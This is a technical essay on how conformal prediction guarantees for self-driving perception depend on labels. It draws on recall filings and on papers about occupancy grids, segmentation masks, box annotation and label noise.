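A vehicle can't brake hard for every leaf and plastic bag, so its software needs some estimate of what would happen if it hit an object. Such an estimate contributed to a collision in Phoenix on 21 May 2024. As Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), one of its vehicles was pulling over at low speed in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The vehicle was damaged, but it had no passengers and nobody was injured. Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

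- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the vehicle's intended path.
- There were no other objects near the pole that the vehicle would have avoided.

The system detected the pole, since it gave the pole a damage score. Waymo does not report which class the system gave the pole. If the class was already "pole", a class set could not have corrected the error. If it was something softer, such as vegetation, adding "pole" to the set would have helped only if the damage score depended on the class and the planner used the highest score in the set. The map was also part of the problem, and Waymo updated the map and the software for all 672 recalled vehicles.

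A designer could calibrate the damage estimate directly, with a score equal to the actual damage minus the predicted damage. But the actual damage, like any label defined by collisions, is unknown for every object that a vehicle avoids. Engineers would have to estimate it from the object's mass and rigidity, or from crash tests.

Other collisions involved chains and gates. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed these to how its system detected or responded to the object. NHTSA had identified seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, all without injuries. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles. Waymo does not separate the two explanations, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 16 collisions a better class set might have prevented. It would not have helped if the system failed to detect the object, and the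 class may already have been correct if the failure was in the response.

The 2026 recall for flooded roads is a clearer example. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on 20 April an unoccupied vehicle on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed but drove into the flooded section. The software had recognised the type of hazard but responded too weakly, so a prediction set containing "flood water" would not have changed the outcome. Waymo first restricted where and when the 3,791 affected vehicles could drive while it worked on a permanent solution.

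### Signals, states and road closures

Sometimes the dangerous attribute is temporary. When a school bus is stopped with its red lights flashing, children may be about to cross, but a class set containing "school bus" would not distinguish it from the same bus in normal traffic. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that Waymo vehicles in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped buses with their lights flashing and stop signs out. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* that none of these cases led to a collision. It updated its software in November 2025, but a year later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it.

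A police officer directing traffic is an even harder case. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) covers two recalls that Waymo filed in November 2026. They affect 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One followed a collision on 8 May 2026. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies), which summarises the filing, reports that a Waymo vehicle stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the vehicle moved forward and collided with another vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

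The system had detected the officer and correctly interpreted the signal, but it wrongly treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of sight. Neither "pedestrian" nor "police officer" indicates whether an instruction still applies, and a hidden officer might have no class prediction set, because there is no detection to attach one to.

In other incidents, the hazard came from several objects together. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described 13 cases from April and May 2026 in which its vehicles entered freeway construction zones. In seven of them, vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. A detector could classify every cone correctly without recognising that the row closed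 the lane. Classifying the whole scene, with "construction zone" as one of the classes, could help the software recognise the zone but would not change how it prioritised hazards.

Class sets also can't help when the detector loses the object or the class list omits the hazard. Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that its stationary robotaxis could lose track of a person lying right next to them and start moving. The company discovered this after an e-scooter rider hit a robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it, and the robotaxi moved off without touching the rider. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox reported that its software might not detect heavy smoke at emergency scenes. Smoke has no clear edges for a bounding box, and if the annotators had no label for it, changing the threshold could not add it to a prediction set.

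These recalls show that a vehicle can classify an object correctly and still misjudge the danger. They are a selective sample, though, and the manufacturers wrote the filings themselves, often in a few sentences. The filings don't show how often each type of error occurs or how many collisions correct classification prevented.

### Calibrating movement instead of class

Conformal prediction can use any label that can be recorded, so a designer could calibrate the predicted movement directly. For an object ahead in the same lane, let m̂ be the distance that the system predicts it will travel in the next two seconds and m the distance it actually travels. A simple score is

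s = m̂ − m,

which is positive when the object moves less than predicted. If the software predicts that a bus will travel 16 m and it travels only 9 m, the score is 7 m. With a threshold of 3 m, the planner would assume that each object might travel 3 m less than predicted. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether the object is a bus, a towed pickup or a car.

However, which direction of prediction error is dangerous depends on the situation. The Cruise and Zoox vehicles predicted too much movement, while the Uber system repeatedly treated a moving pedestrian as stationary. For objects beside or crossing the vehicle's path, it is safer to calibrate the distance between the predicted and actual positions in any direction, |p̂ − p|, and to treat every position within q metres of the prediction as possible. This region grows quickly as the prediction reaches further ahead, and a planner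 that avoids all of it may be unable to pass an ordinary cyclist.

Like the open car doors in the first example, unusual movements are too rare to affect a threshold computed from all objects, so they would need a separate one. Computing that threshold at a miscoverage level of 1% takes at least 99 examples. If one vehicle in 10,000 were being towed at an angle, collecting 99 examples would take about a million recorded vehicles. Someone would also have to think of recording that attribute before the first collision.

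## What does an occupancy label count as occupied?

A planner can steer around an obstacle without knowing what it is. Occupancy grids support this by dividing the space around the vehicle into small cells (voxels in 3D), each free, occupied or unknown. A shopping cart that fits no class can still occupy cells. Calibrating such a grid requires a ground-truth label for every cell. Nobody can label hundreds of thousands of cells per frame by hand, so a program derives the labels from lidar scans, and its rules determine what can count as an obstacle. These rules vary even for the same data. *OccGen* (2024) uses two sets of occupancy labels, nuScenes-Occupancy and Occ3D-nuScenes, that different groups built from the same nuScenes drives.

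### How Occ3D builds its labels

*Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules behind Occ3D-nuScenes. The grid extends 40 m from the vehicle in each horizontal direction, and from 1 m below the vehicle's reference point to 5.4 m above it. It is divided into 0.4 m cells, giving 200 × 200 × 16 = 640,000 cells. The program fills them in four steps.

1. **Accumulate points.** One lidar sweep hits only a small part of each surface, so the program combines many sweeps. It adds up the points on the static scene directly. For a moving object, it takes the points inside the annotated box in each frame, combines them in the box's own coordinates and puts the result at the object's current position.
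2. **Fill the gaps.** Annotators label only some of the frames. Points in the others take the most common class among their nearest labelled neighbours, and a surface reconstruction closes the remaining holes.
3. **Work out what the sensors could see.** The program traces a ray from the lidar to every point. A cell that contains a point is occupied, a cell that rays only pass through is free, and any other cell is unobserved. A similar test for the cameras keeps the first occupied cell along each line of sight and marks everything behind it as unobserved.
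4. **Trim with the images.** Noise makes objects look larger than they are. Along each line of sight, the program finds the first cell whose class matches the image pixel and resets the cells in front of it to free.

Tian and colleagues compared the labels with hand-drawn image masks on the Waymo version of the dataset. Points from a single sweep matched 8.5% of the vehicle pixels. Combining frames raised this to 40%, and converting the points to 0.1 m cells raised it to 91%.

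Objects outside the class list, such as trash cans and boards on the sidewalk, get the label "general object". This is an advantage over box labels, which often leave such objects out. But models did poorly on this class. The best of four camera-based models on the Waymo version had an IoU of 6.3% for general objects, compared with 28.1% for vehicles. The models may still have marked some of the missed cells as occupied, but under another class.

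### Hazards that the rules can remove

Occupancy labels represent the parked car from the first example better than boxes did. Its open door lies outside the annotated box, but because the car isn't moving, the points on the door accumulate with the static scene and fill cells where the door is.

A load that sticks out of a moving vehicle is harder to label. Suppose a ladder extends 1 m beyond the box around a van. Its points don't travel with the box, so the program adds them to the static scene wherever the ladder was in each frame, which leaves a trail along the road. Tian and colleagues describe the same kind of blur for running animals that have no box and for people swinging their arms. Trimming may then remove some of the trail and possibly part of the ladder.

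Whether a thin wire is labelled occupied depends on both the lidar and the trimming. If no laser pulse returns from the wire, every ray passes through and its cells are labelled free. If a single pulse returns, the cell counts as occupied, however many other rays crossed it, and a 0.4 m cell makes the wire much thicker than it is. But if the wire hangs in front of a building and the image mask assigns the wire's pixels to the building, the trimming step resets the wire's cells to free.

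Trimming seems to improve the labels overall. For bicyclists, it raised the share of labelled pixels that agreed with the image masks from 51% to 82%. Part of that gain arises because the trimming also uses image masks.

Evaluation can also leave out people hidden behind other objects. The cells behind a parked van are unobserved, and Tian and colleagues evaluate models only on cells that both the lidar and the cameras observed. This is fair when comparing models, because a camera can't see through a van, but a guarantee calibrated on the same cells doesn't apply to the space from which a pedestrian may step out. A planner that treats the hidden cells as free would be relying on an assumption that calibration didn't test. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) instead assumes that each hidden region may contain a moving obstacle, and keeps the robot clear of everywhere such an obstacle could reach.

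The labels cover only the space inside the grid. A load hanging from a crane 6 m above the road is outside it, and so is a stationary truck 50 m ahead, even though a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 62.5 m to stop.

### What an error rate per cell permits

Suppose a conformal procedure guarantees the right state for 99.9% of cells. In a grid of 640,000 cells, that allows 640 errors. A pedestrian 0.5 m wide, 0.5 m deep and 1.7 m tall typically touches 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 cells. The model could therefore mark every cell of 32 pedestrians as free in every frame and still meet the target.

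The target is this weak because almost all cells are free. *α-OCC* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in SemanticKITTI, an occupancy dataset with 0.2 m cells, 92.91% of cells are empty and 0.007% belong to people. A model that called every cell free would therefore meet a 90% target. A model that missed every person but got all other cells right would be right on 99.993% of cells.

A Bonferroni correction is an impractical way to guarantee all the cells at once. At α = 0.1, each of the 640,000 cells would be allowed an error rate of about 0.00000016, which would require about 6.4 million calibration examples. *CoSMO* (2026) instead combines the errors of all cells near the robot into one score, so a single threshold covers them together. Its safety result assumes that the robot detects obstacles reliably and that its camera sees the whole neighbourhood at every step. The guarantee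 covers how much distance each kind of obstacle needs, but does not protect against obstacles the robot fails to detect.

Cells also fit the exchangeability assumption poorly, because neighbouring cells tend to be wrong together. *KEPT* (2026), which calibrates zones that a robot must stay out of, therefore treats its coverage on held-out recordings as evidence, not proof. *Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees* (2026) considers robots whose guarantees fall below target because of such correlations, and tries to restore the target by combining their maps.

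### Two thresholds in α-OCC

Su and colleagues try to protect rare classes directly. Their method uses one threshold to determine whether a cell is occupied and another to determine which classes it might contain.

For each cell, the model gives a probability p₁ for "empty" and p₂, …, p_M for the other classes. The occupancy score is

s = p₁ log(p₁/ε) + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_M log p_M,

where ε is a small constant. The score is low when "empty" is improbable, and also when the remaining probability is spread over many classes. Suppose ε = 0.01 and two cells both have p₁ = 0.6. In one, the other 0.4 is all on "car", and the score is 2.09. In the other, four classes have 0.1 each, and the score is 1.54. Choosing the most probable class would make both cells free. With a threshold of 1.8, the cell with the scattered probabilities becomes occupied. Su and colleagues argue that this helps with rare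 classes, because a model often recognises that something is there without being able to tell what.

The procedure then has three steps.

1. Take the calibration cells labelled "person" and compute the usual conformal threshold from their scores, with a miscoverage level α_o. Do the same for any other class that needs protection.
2. Mark a new cell as occupied if its score is below any of these thresholds. The formula for the score is the same for every class, so in practice the highest threshold decides. The class that is hardest to find therefore determines how many cells the planner must avoid.
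3. For cells marked as occupied, build a class set with a separate threshold for each class, as in class-conditional coverage, at a level α_s. All other cells get an empty set and count as free.

At least 1 − α_o of person cells should then be occupied, and at least (1 − α_o)(1 − α_s) should also have "person" in their set. The proof multiplies the two rates without accounting for the fact that the same calibration data determine both thresholds. Andéol and colleagues solved this problem in their sequential method with a second, stricter threshold. With so many cells, reusing the data probably has little effect.

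Su and colleagues tested the method on SemanticKITTI, KITTI-360 and Occ3D-nuScenes, mostly with VoxFormer and OccFormer, two networks that predict occupancy from camera images. In one test, the model originally marked 20.69% of person cells as occupied, and the IoU for all occupied cells was 45.85%. The new threshold raised the share for people to 30% and lowered the IoU to 44.38%. Su and colleagues report this in the abstract as a 45% improvement, which is correct in relative terms, but 70% of person cells were still marked free. The KL-based score (named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how two distributions differ) did better than two simpler scores at the same recall.

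The labels make these figures hard to interpret. SemanticKITTI's method of accumulating sweeps leaves ghost trails behind moving people, and nearly all the people in its validation data are moving. Some of the "person" cells counted as missed are therefore empty space that somebody had walked through.

For the class sets, the baselines were standard conformal prediction and class-conditional prediction without the occupancy step. This table shows the results for Occ3D-nuScenes with BEVStereo, another camera-based model. The coverage gap is the difference between actual and target coverage, averaged across classes.

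| Method | Coverage gap | Classes per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1931 | 0.2481 |
| Class-conditional | 0.0070 | 0.0341 |
| Two thresholds | 0.0069 | 0.0316 |

The average set is so small because most cells have empty sets. Most of the improvement over standard prediction comes from calibrating each class separately, and the occupancy step adds little here. The occupancy step helped more on SemanticKITTI, where it made the sets up to 79% smaller than class-conditional ones.

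Coverage can be low even when the coverage gap is small. The target error for each class is the model's original error multiplied by a factor, which was 0.86 in the main comparison. In an example from Su and colleagues, a model gets 90% of person cells wrong and the factor is 0.9, so the target error α is 81%. The sets then need to contain "person" for only 19% of person cells. If 30% of person cells are occupied, the sets must contain "person" for 63% of the occupied ones, since 0.30 × 0.63 = 0.19.

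### Recall for one person

Even a high recall for person cells doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Ten pedestrians with 20 cells each fill 200 cells, so a recall of 90% allows 20 missed cells. If each person loses two cells, a planner that avoids occupied space still avoids everyone, but if one person loses all 20, the vehicle may drive at that person. At a recall of 30%, seven of the ten could be missing completely. Errors are likely to cluster like this because deep shadow makes a person's whole body hard to see.

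A designer could calibrate over people instead of cells. Each labelled person's score would be the fifth-lowest occupancy score among that person's cells. With a threshold computed from these scores, at least 1 − α of people would have five or more cells marked occupied. To protect the side that the vehicle would hit, the designer could use only the cells facing the vehicle. Both versions require knowing which cells belong to which person. Tian and colleagues leave such identity numbers to future work, although the annotated boxes could supply them. The threshold would probably also mark many empty cells as occupied.

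### Guarantees for image masks

Similar choices arise for segmentation masks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. Mossina, Dalmau and Andéol (2024), in *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation*, give each pixel a set with every class whose probability is at least 1 − λ. They then use conformal risk control to choose λ for one of three losses:

- 1 if the set for any pixel omits the labelled class, and 0 otherwise;
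- 1 if the share of covered pixels is below a minimum τ, and 0 otherwise;
- the share of uncovered pixels.

The strictest loss puts almost every class into the set of almost every pixel, which gives a planner no useful information. The other two give usable masks but can omit a whole person. With the camera from the earlier examples, a pedestrian at 10 m fits in a box of 50 × 170 pixels, or 0.92% of a 1280 × 720 image. An average loss of 1% would allow the mask to miss one such pedestrian in every image. With τ = 99%, an image whose only error was missing this pedestrian would have a loss of 0. At 50 m, the box shrinks to 10 × 34 pixels, and a 1% loss would allow the mask to miss 27 pedestrians.

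On Cityscapes, which has 19 classes, a target of 5% uncovered pixels left the network's original masks unchanged because they already met it. The sets averaged 1.23 classes per pixel at a 1% target and 2.00 at 0.5%. Mossina and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to calibrate only on priority classes such as pedestrians, which they leave to future work. The other is a weighted loss that measures the uncovered share of each class separately. If all 19 classes appeared in an image with equal weights, missing every pedestrian pixel would add 1/19, or 5.3%, to the loss, however small the pedestrians were.

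Pixel labels give the class of the nearest visible surface. A pedestrian hidden behind a van has no pixels, so the mask can be correct at every pixel and still omit the pedestrian. The mask also contains no distances. Pixels without a label, which datasets often call void, add nothing to the uncovered share, so an object that annotators did not label cannot raise the loss.

### An ellipsoid around the measured points

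A reference can also come from the sensor. In *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*, Dong, Wu and Fang (2026) fit the smallest ellipsoid around the points that a depth sensor measures on each obstacle. Because the measurements are noisy, some of the true points may lie outside it. The score γ is the smallest number, never below 1, for which stretching every axis by √γ makes the ellipsoid contain all the true points.

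With 5,000 calibration examples and 95% coverage, the threshold was 1.346, so each axis of the ellipsoids grew by 16%. In simulations with randomly placed obstacles, a robot using the enlarged ellipsoids succeeded in 96.1% of trials, compared with 90.7% without the enlargement. This is evidence that the margin helps against sensor noise.

The reference has an advantage over hand-drawn boxes because a point on an open car door counts regardless of the annotation guidelines. But Dong and colleagues define the "true point cloud" as the noise-free positions of the points that the sensor measured, so any part of an obstacle that returned no measurement has no points to cover.

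Suppose a robot approaches a parked car from behind and measures points only on its nearly flat rear. Seen from above, the ellipsoid fitted to those points might be 1.8 m wide, like the car, and 0.10 m deep. Enlarging it by 16% adds 0.14 m at each end and less than 0.01 m at the front and back. The enlarged ellipsoid can contain every true point and still leave out almost all of the car's 4.5 m length. The omission often does no harm, because the robot measures more of the car as it drives past and fits a new ellipsoid. It is more dangerous when part of an object sticks out behind a corner and comes into view only when the robot is too close to stop.

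Scanning each calibration obstacle from all sides would add the missing surfaces to the reference, but covering them with this score would make the ellipsoid far too large. The ellipsoid extends 0.05 m behind its centre and would have to extend about 4.5 m to reach the front of the car, a factor of 90. Since every axis grows by the same factor, it would also become 162 m wide.

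## What if the label is wrong or leaves out part of the object?

An ellipsoid around sensor points at least starts from measurements. A box drawn by an annotator also depends on that person's attention, judgement and instructions. Annotators may place an edge slightly too far in or out at random, or all leave out the same part of an object because a guideline requires it. They may also miss the object altogether or disagree about what it is. Calibration treats the label as the truth in every case. Random errors usually make prediction sets larger than necessary, while a consistent omission makes them too small.

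### What a box can record

Waymo's lidar boxes have only a position, a size and a heading, so they can't represent an open door. If a car is 1.8 m wide and its door extends 0.9 m, the annotator can leave the door out or widen the whole box to 2.7 m, which marks empty space along the rest of that side as occupied. Side mirrors and overhanging loads force the same choice, so any guideline makes the box wrong somewhere. The boxes also can't tilt, so a 16 m truck on a ramp 5 percentage points steeper than the road under the ego vehicle needs a box about 0.8 m taller than the truck.

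Waymo creates the lidar and camera labels independently, so the edges of the same car may be in different places in each. Only vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs get 3D labels, so a mattress on the road would not have one.

The *nuScenes* (2020) dataset came with its annotator instructions, so a designer can check what the annotators had to include. But later filtering can still remove a label. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) explains that the official nuScenes evaluation excludes annotated objects with no lidar or radar return. The documentation of MMDetection3D, a toolkit for training 3D detectors, describes a similar filter, which generally keeps a box only if it contains at least one lidar or radar point. Suppose a pedestrian is briefly hidden behind a van and the annotators keep a box there. If no sensor point falls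 inside the box, a guarantee calibrated on data filtered this way doesn't cover that pedestrian, even though the annotators labelled them.

The evaluation also ignores objects beyond a distance that depends on their class. Traffic cones and barriers count only within 30 m of the vehicle, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists within 40 m, and other vehicles within 50 m. A vehicle that needs 40 m to stop would have to start braking for a barrier before the barrier counted.

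### Visible-only and full-extent boxes

Annotators also need a rule for the parts of an object that the sensors can't see. A visible-only box surrounds just the measured points, while a full-extent (or amodal) box also includes an estimate of the hidden parts. A lidar directly behind a 4.5 m long car may measure only the rear, so the visible-only box might be 0.3 m deep.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AmodalBox*, automate the full-extent version. Their program works in five steps.

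1. Find the object in the camera images and collect the lidar points that fall on it.
2. Take the image in which the object looks largest and use a generative model to turn it into a complete 3D shape, including the hidden side.
3. Compare the real image with a rendered view of this shape, so that each lidar point is paired with a point on the shape.
4. Find the scale, heading and position that best align the pairs, while pulling the scale towards a typical size for the class.
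5. Fit a box around the aligned shape.

The program combines points from many frames for a parked car, but for a moving car it estimates the scale once and reuses it in the other frames.

Lee and colleagues trained detectors on these automatic labels and tested them against human-drawn boxes. On nuScenes, mean average precision reached 42.8%, compared with 28.7% for a version of OV-SCAN, an earlier automatic method. (The original OV-SCAN reached 31.1%.) The gain was especially large for buses, from 19.9% to 51.4%. This is good evidence that a generated shape helps a program reproduce the extent that people would draw. But the human boxes were the reference, so the test did not measure whether either kind of box reaches the object's real surface.

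Mixing the two kinds of label can undo a conformal margin. Suppose a detector correctly predicts a car's full 4.5 m length, but the calibration labels are visible-only. At the far end, the predicted box extends 4.2 m beyond the label, so the score is −4.2 m. If most calibration cars are like this, the threshold may be about −4 m, and the procedure cuts the box down to the rear 0.5 m of the car. As with the pixel margins, setting negative thresholds to zero prevents this. Conversely, a detector that predicts visible-only boxes needs a margin of about 4.2 m at the far end to cover full-extent labels.

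The visible-only label contains the surface that matters to a vehicle following the car. It is less useful to a vehicle about to turn in front of the car, because the hidden bonnet may be in that vehicle's path.

### A margin that covers the label but not the surface

Suppose a detector's box stops short of the labelled surface by a distance spread evenly between 0 and 0.50 m. The 90% margin is then 0.45 m. But every label stops 0.15 m inside the real surface, perhaps because annotators followed a rule like the one in Kognic's example and left out the side mirrors. If s is the shortfall from the label, the shortfall from the real surface is s + 0.15. The margin contains the real surface only when

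s + 0.15 ≤ 0.45, or s ≤ 0.30,

which is true for 60% of objects. Measured coverage is still 90%.

A larger test set cannot reveal the difference if its annotators follow the same rule. Shortfalls measured from its labels are also spread evenly between 0 and 0.50 m, so the margin still covers 90% of them. Every score compares a predicted box with a labelled one, and neither includes the missing 0.15 m. The test results would be the same if the labels stopped 0.40 m inside the surface, even though real coverage would then be only 10%.

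A more accurate detector can make real coverage worse. Suppose further training on the same labels reduces the shortfalls to between 0 and 0.10 m. The 90% margin falls to 0.09 m, but every real surface is at least 0.15 m outside the predicted box, so real coverage is zero. The old detector's large errors had required a wide margin, which happened to cover some of the mirrors.

Only a measurement that does not follow the annotation rule, such as a close-range scan of parked cars with their mirrors, can reveal the omission. A sample of 20 cars can be enough, because the 0.45 m margin should contain the real surface of about 18 of them if real coverage is 90%, but only about 12 if it is 60%. Once the designer knows the omission is 0.15 m, widening the margin to 0.60 m restores 90% coverage of the real surface.

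### Why random label errors are usually less dangerous

Random errors spread the scores out, which tends to raise the threshold. The table shows this for a detector whose boxes stop short of the real surface by 0 to 0.50 m, again spread evenly. Only the calibration labels differ between rows.

| Position of the labels | 90% margin | Real surfaces covered |
|---|---|---|
| On the real surface | 0.45 m | 90% |
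| Always 0.15 m inside it | 0.30 m | 60% |
| 0.15 m inside it for half the objects, otherwise correct | 0.40 m | 80% |
| 0.15 m inside or outside it, with equal chance | 0.55 m | 100% |
| Always 0.15 m outside it | 0.60 m | 100% |

An error of 0.15 m can therefore lower coverage by 30 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on its direction. If the designer can't avoid bias, boxes drawn too loosely are safer than boxes drawn too tightly.

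Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, give a general condition. Write s for the score computed from the real label and s̃ for the score from the recorded one. If

P(s̃ ≤ t) ≤ P(s ≤ t) for every t,

then calibrating on the recorded labels still covers the real ones at a rate of at least 1 − α. In other words, label errors must make large scores more common. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the fourth row of the table, it fails at t = 0, because 15% of the recorded scores are negative and none of the real ones are. Coverage still rises, because the threshold depends on the upper end of the scores.

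For continuous labels such as box edges, Einbinder and colleagues prove that coverage holds if the distribution of the real label for a given input is symmetric with a single peak, the label error is independent and symmetric around zero, and the prediction interval contains the median. For class labels, the proof assumes that the errors move the class probabilities closer to equal without changing their order, and that the set contains the most likely classes.

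They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one annotator's label per image and checked whether the prediction sets contained the majority's choice. The single labels differed from the majority's on about 5% of the images. Coverage of the majority label rose from 90% to about 93% because the sets were larger.

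### Label errors that break the guarantee

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) argue in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, an earlier version of the work, that correction is unnecessary "except for pathological data distributions or noise sources". But their simulations include failures that could easily happen in driving data.

One simulation relabelled objects from the rarest class as the most frequent class, and coverage fell below the 90% target. Sets built from running totals of the probabilities lost less coverage than sets built from one minus the probability. Annotators would make the same kind of error if they recorded wheelchair users as ordinary pedestrians. A separate threshold for the rare class would not fix this, because it would be calculated only from the cases that annotators recognised, which are presumably the easier ones.

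For continuous labels, coverage fell when the errors were always positive and when they pulled every label towards the average. In the second simulation, the recorded label was

Ỹ = Y − U·(Y − average of Y),

with U drawn evenly between 0 and 0.5, so a label lost a quarter of its distance from the average on average. A van whose ladder makes it 1 m longer than the average vehicle would get a label 0.25 m too short. The pull towards a typical size in AmodalBox could have a similar effect on unusual vehicles.

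The positive errors did no damage when the model was trained on clean labels and only the calibration labels were biased. That result depends on the score, which counted errors at both ends of an interval. Suppose a detector finds the real surface exactly, but the labelled surface is 0.15 m inside it. The absolute error is 0.15 m, so the box gets a margin it doesn't need. The signed score is −0.15 m, so the box shrinks by that amount unless the designer sets negative margins to zero. But if the detector was trained on labels with the same omission, it predicts the labelled surface, and both scores are zero.

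Einbinder and colleagues (2024) prove that no general guarantee is possible, because for any label errors that change the distribution of labels there is a score for which coverage falls. They also describe a correction for errors of known size. If the probabilities of any event under the real and recorded labels differ by at most ε, the designer can lower the miscoverage level to

α − 2εn/(n+1).

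Both versions of the paper print a plus sign in the formula, but that would raise the miscoverage level and make the sets smaller. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the correction uses up almost all of the permitted 10% miscoverage. With the 0.15 m omission, the difference is at least 0.30 and the formula gives a negative level. Einbinder and colleagues doubt that their correction is useful, because ε is hard to estimate without clean labels.

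Other methods need different information. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) adjusts the sets for random errors in class labels, mainly to keep the sets no larger than necessary. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) removes the gap for a system that recalibrates continuously, if every wrong class is equally likely and the error rate is known. *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2026) uses extra features available only during training to reweight the data, or fills in corrupted labels while preserving their uncertainty. These methods might help if, for example, the number of lidar points on an object predicted how badly its label was wrong, but they could not recover a mirror that is absent from every label and feature.

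### Objects that nobody labelled

In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) looked for missing labels in two lidar datasets, the public Lyft Level 5 dataset and one from their own organisation. Commercial vendors had labelled both. In the Lyft data, they found errors in 32 of the 46 validation scenes. The unlabelled objects included a truck within 25 m of the vehicle and moving cars within about 20 m. They also checked a 15-second scene from the internal dataset exhaustively and found 24 objects with no label in any frame.

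Their program, Fixy, runs a lidar detector over the recording and keeps the tracks that no human label overlaps. It ranks these tracks by how plausible their size and speed are, and an auditor checks the top ones. In the exhaustively checked scene, its ten highest-ranked candidates for each class included 18 of the 24 missing objects. It also found a motorcycle that the organisation's first audit had missed. The motorcycle was close to the ego vehicle, but other vehicles hid it for all but a fraction of a second.

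Fixy can only find objects that a detector reports. If both the annotators and the detector miss an object, Fixy won't find it and the planner gets no warning. The audit also doesn't give the share of objects without a label, because a single error puts a scene among the 32.

That share determines how much a missing label can lower coverage. If annotators miss a fraction m of the real objects and the sets cover at least 1 − α of the labelled ones, then

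real coverage ≥ (1 − m)(1 − α).

Suppose a set of recordings contains 1,000 real objects and 40 have no label. At 90% coverage, the enlarged boxes contain 864 of the 960 labelled objects. If they also contain 10 of the 40 unlabelled objects, coverage of all 1,000 objects is 87.4%. The loss is small on average, but all 40 could be motorcycles that were visible for less than a second. The detector could miss every one of them without affecting the calibration result.

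Missing labels can also lead the designer to set the confidence threshold too high. A correct detection of an unlabelled motorcycle counts as a false alarm. So does a correct box around a police car in nuScenes, because the class list leaves out police vehicles, as Deniz and Koçyiğit point out. If the designer raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, the detector may miss real objects.

Random mistakes in lists of objects can be harmless. Einbinder and colleagues collected new annotations for 117 COCO photographs, in which individual annotators missed or wrongly added about 1.75 object classes per image. When they calibrated conformal risk control on 105 of these images, the share of missed classes, measured against the official labels, stayed within the target. Their proof for image masks assumes, among other things, that errors in different pixels are independent. It does not apply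 when an annotator overlooks a pedestrian, because that mistake omits all of the person's pixels together.

### When annotators disagree

In the dark, six of ten annotators might label an object at the roadside as a pole and four as a pedestrian. Most datasets record the majority's choice, so the label is "pole" and the disagreement disappears. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, show what this does to coverage. Suppose 30% of the objects in a dataset are as ambiguous as this one, and the annotators agree on the rest. If every set contains only the majority label, coverage of the recorded labels is 100%. Coverage of the individual opinions is

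0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 88%.

To cover 95% of the opinions, at least 58% of the sets for ambiguous objects would have to include "pedestrian" as well.

Stutz and colleagues found such a gap in photographs of skin conditions, which dermatologists often disagreed about. Sets calibrated to cover the majority label 72% of the time covered the experts' own opinions about 10 percentage points less often, on average.

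They turn the opinions into probabilities (0.6 for pole and 0.4 for pedestrian) and draw calibration labels at random from them. If the procedure draws one label for each object, ordinary conformal prediction applies and coverage is at least 1 − α, as *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026) explains. Drawing several labels per object makes the result depend less on chance, but the labels for one object are not independent, and the proven minimum coverage drops to 1 − 2α, which is 90% instead of 95% at α = 0.05. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces the rank-based calculation with one that keeps the minimum at 1 − α even with several labels.

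This result differs from that of the CIFAR-10H experiment, where disagreement among annotators raised coverage, because the two studies counted different things as the truth. Einbinder and colleagues calibrated on individual opinions and tested against the majority opinion, which varies less, while Stutz and colleagues did the reverse.

When annotators' opinions serve as labels, the guarantee applies to what an annotator would say. Stutz and colleagues consider this the best possible guarantee when the true label is never available. In driving data, an unclear object at the roadside may turn out to be a pedestrian as the vehicle gets closer, and annotators can then correct the label in the earlier frames. Those images stay ambiguous but now have clear labels, which is what calibration needs. If the vehicle never approaches the object, it stays ambiguous, and drawing labels from the annotators'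 opinions is safer than labelling by vote.

### Labels that are out of date when used

Even a perfect label gives an object's position only at the moment of measurement, and the vehicle acts later. Suppose the brakes respond 0.2 s after the scan. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 0.30 m in that time. If the pedestrian is walking towards the vehicle's path and the detector's shortfalls are again spread evenly from 0 to 0.50 m, the 0.45 m margin is wide enough only when the original shortfall was at most 0.15 m. The margin therefore covers 90% of the labels but only 30% of the pedestrian's positions when the brakes respond.

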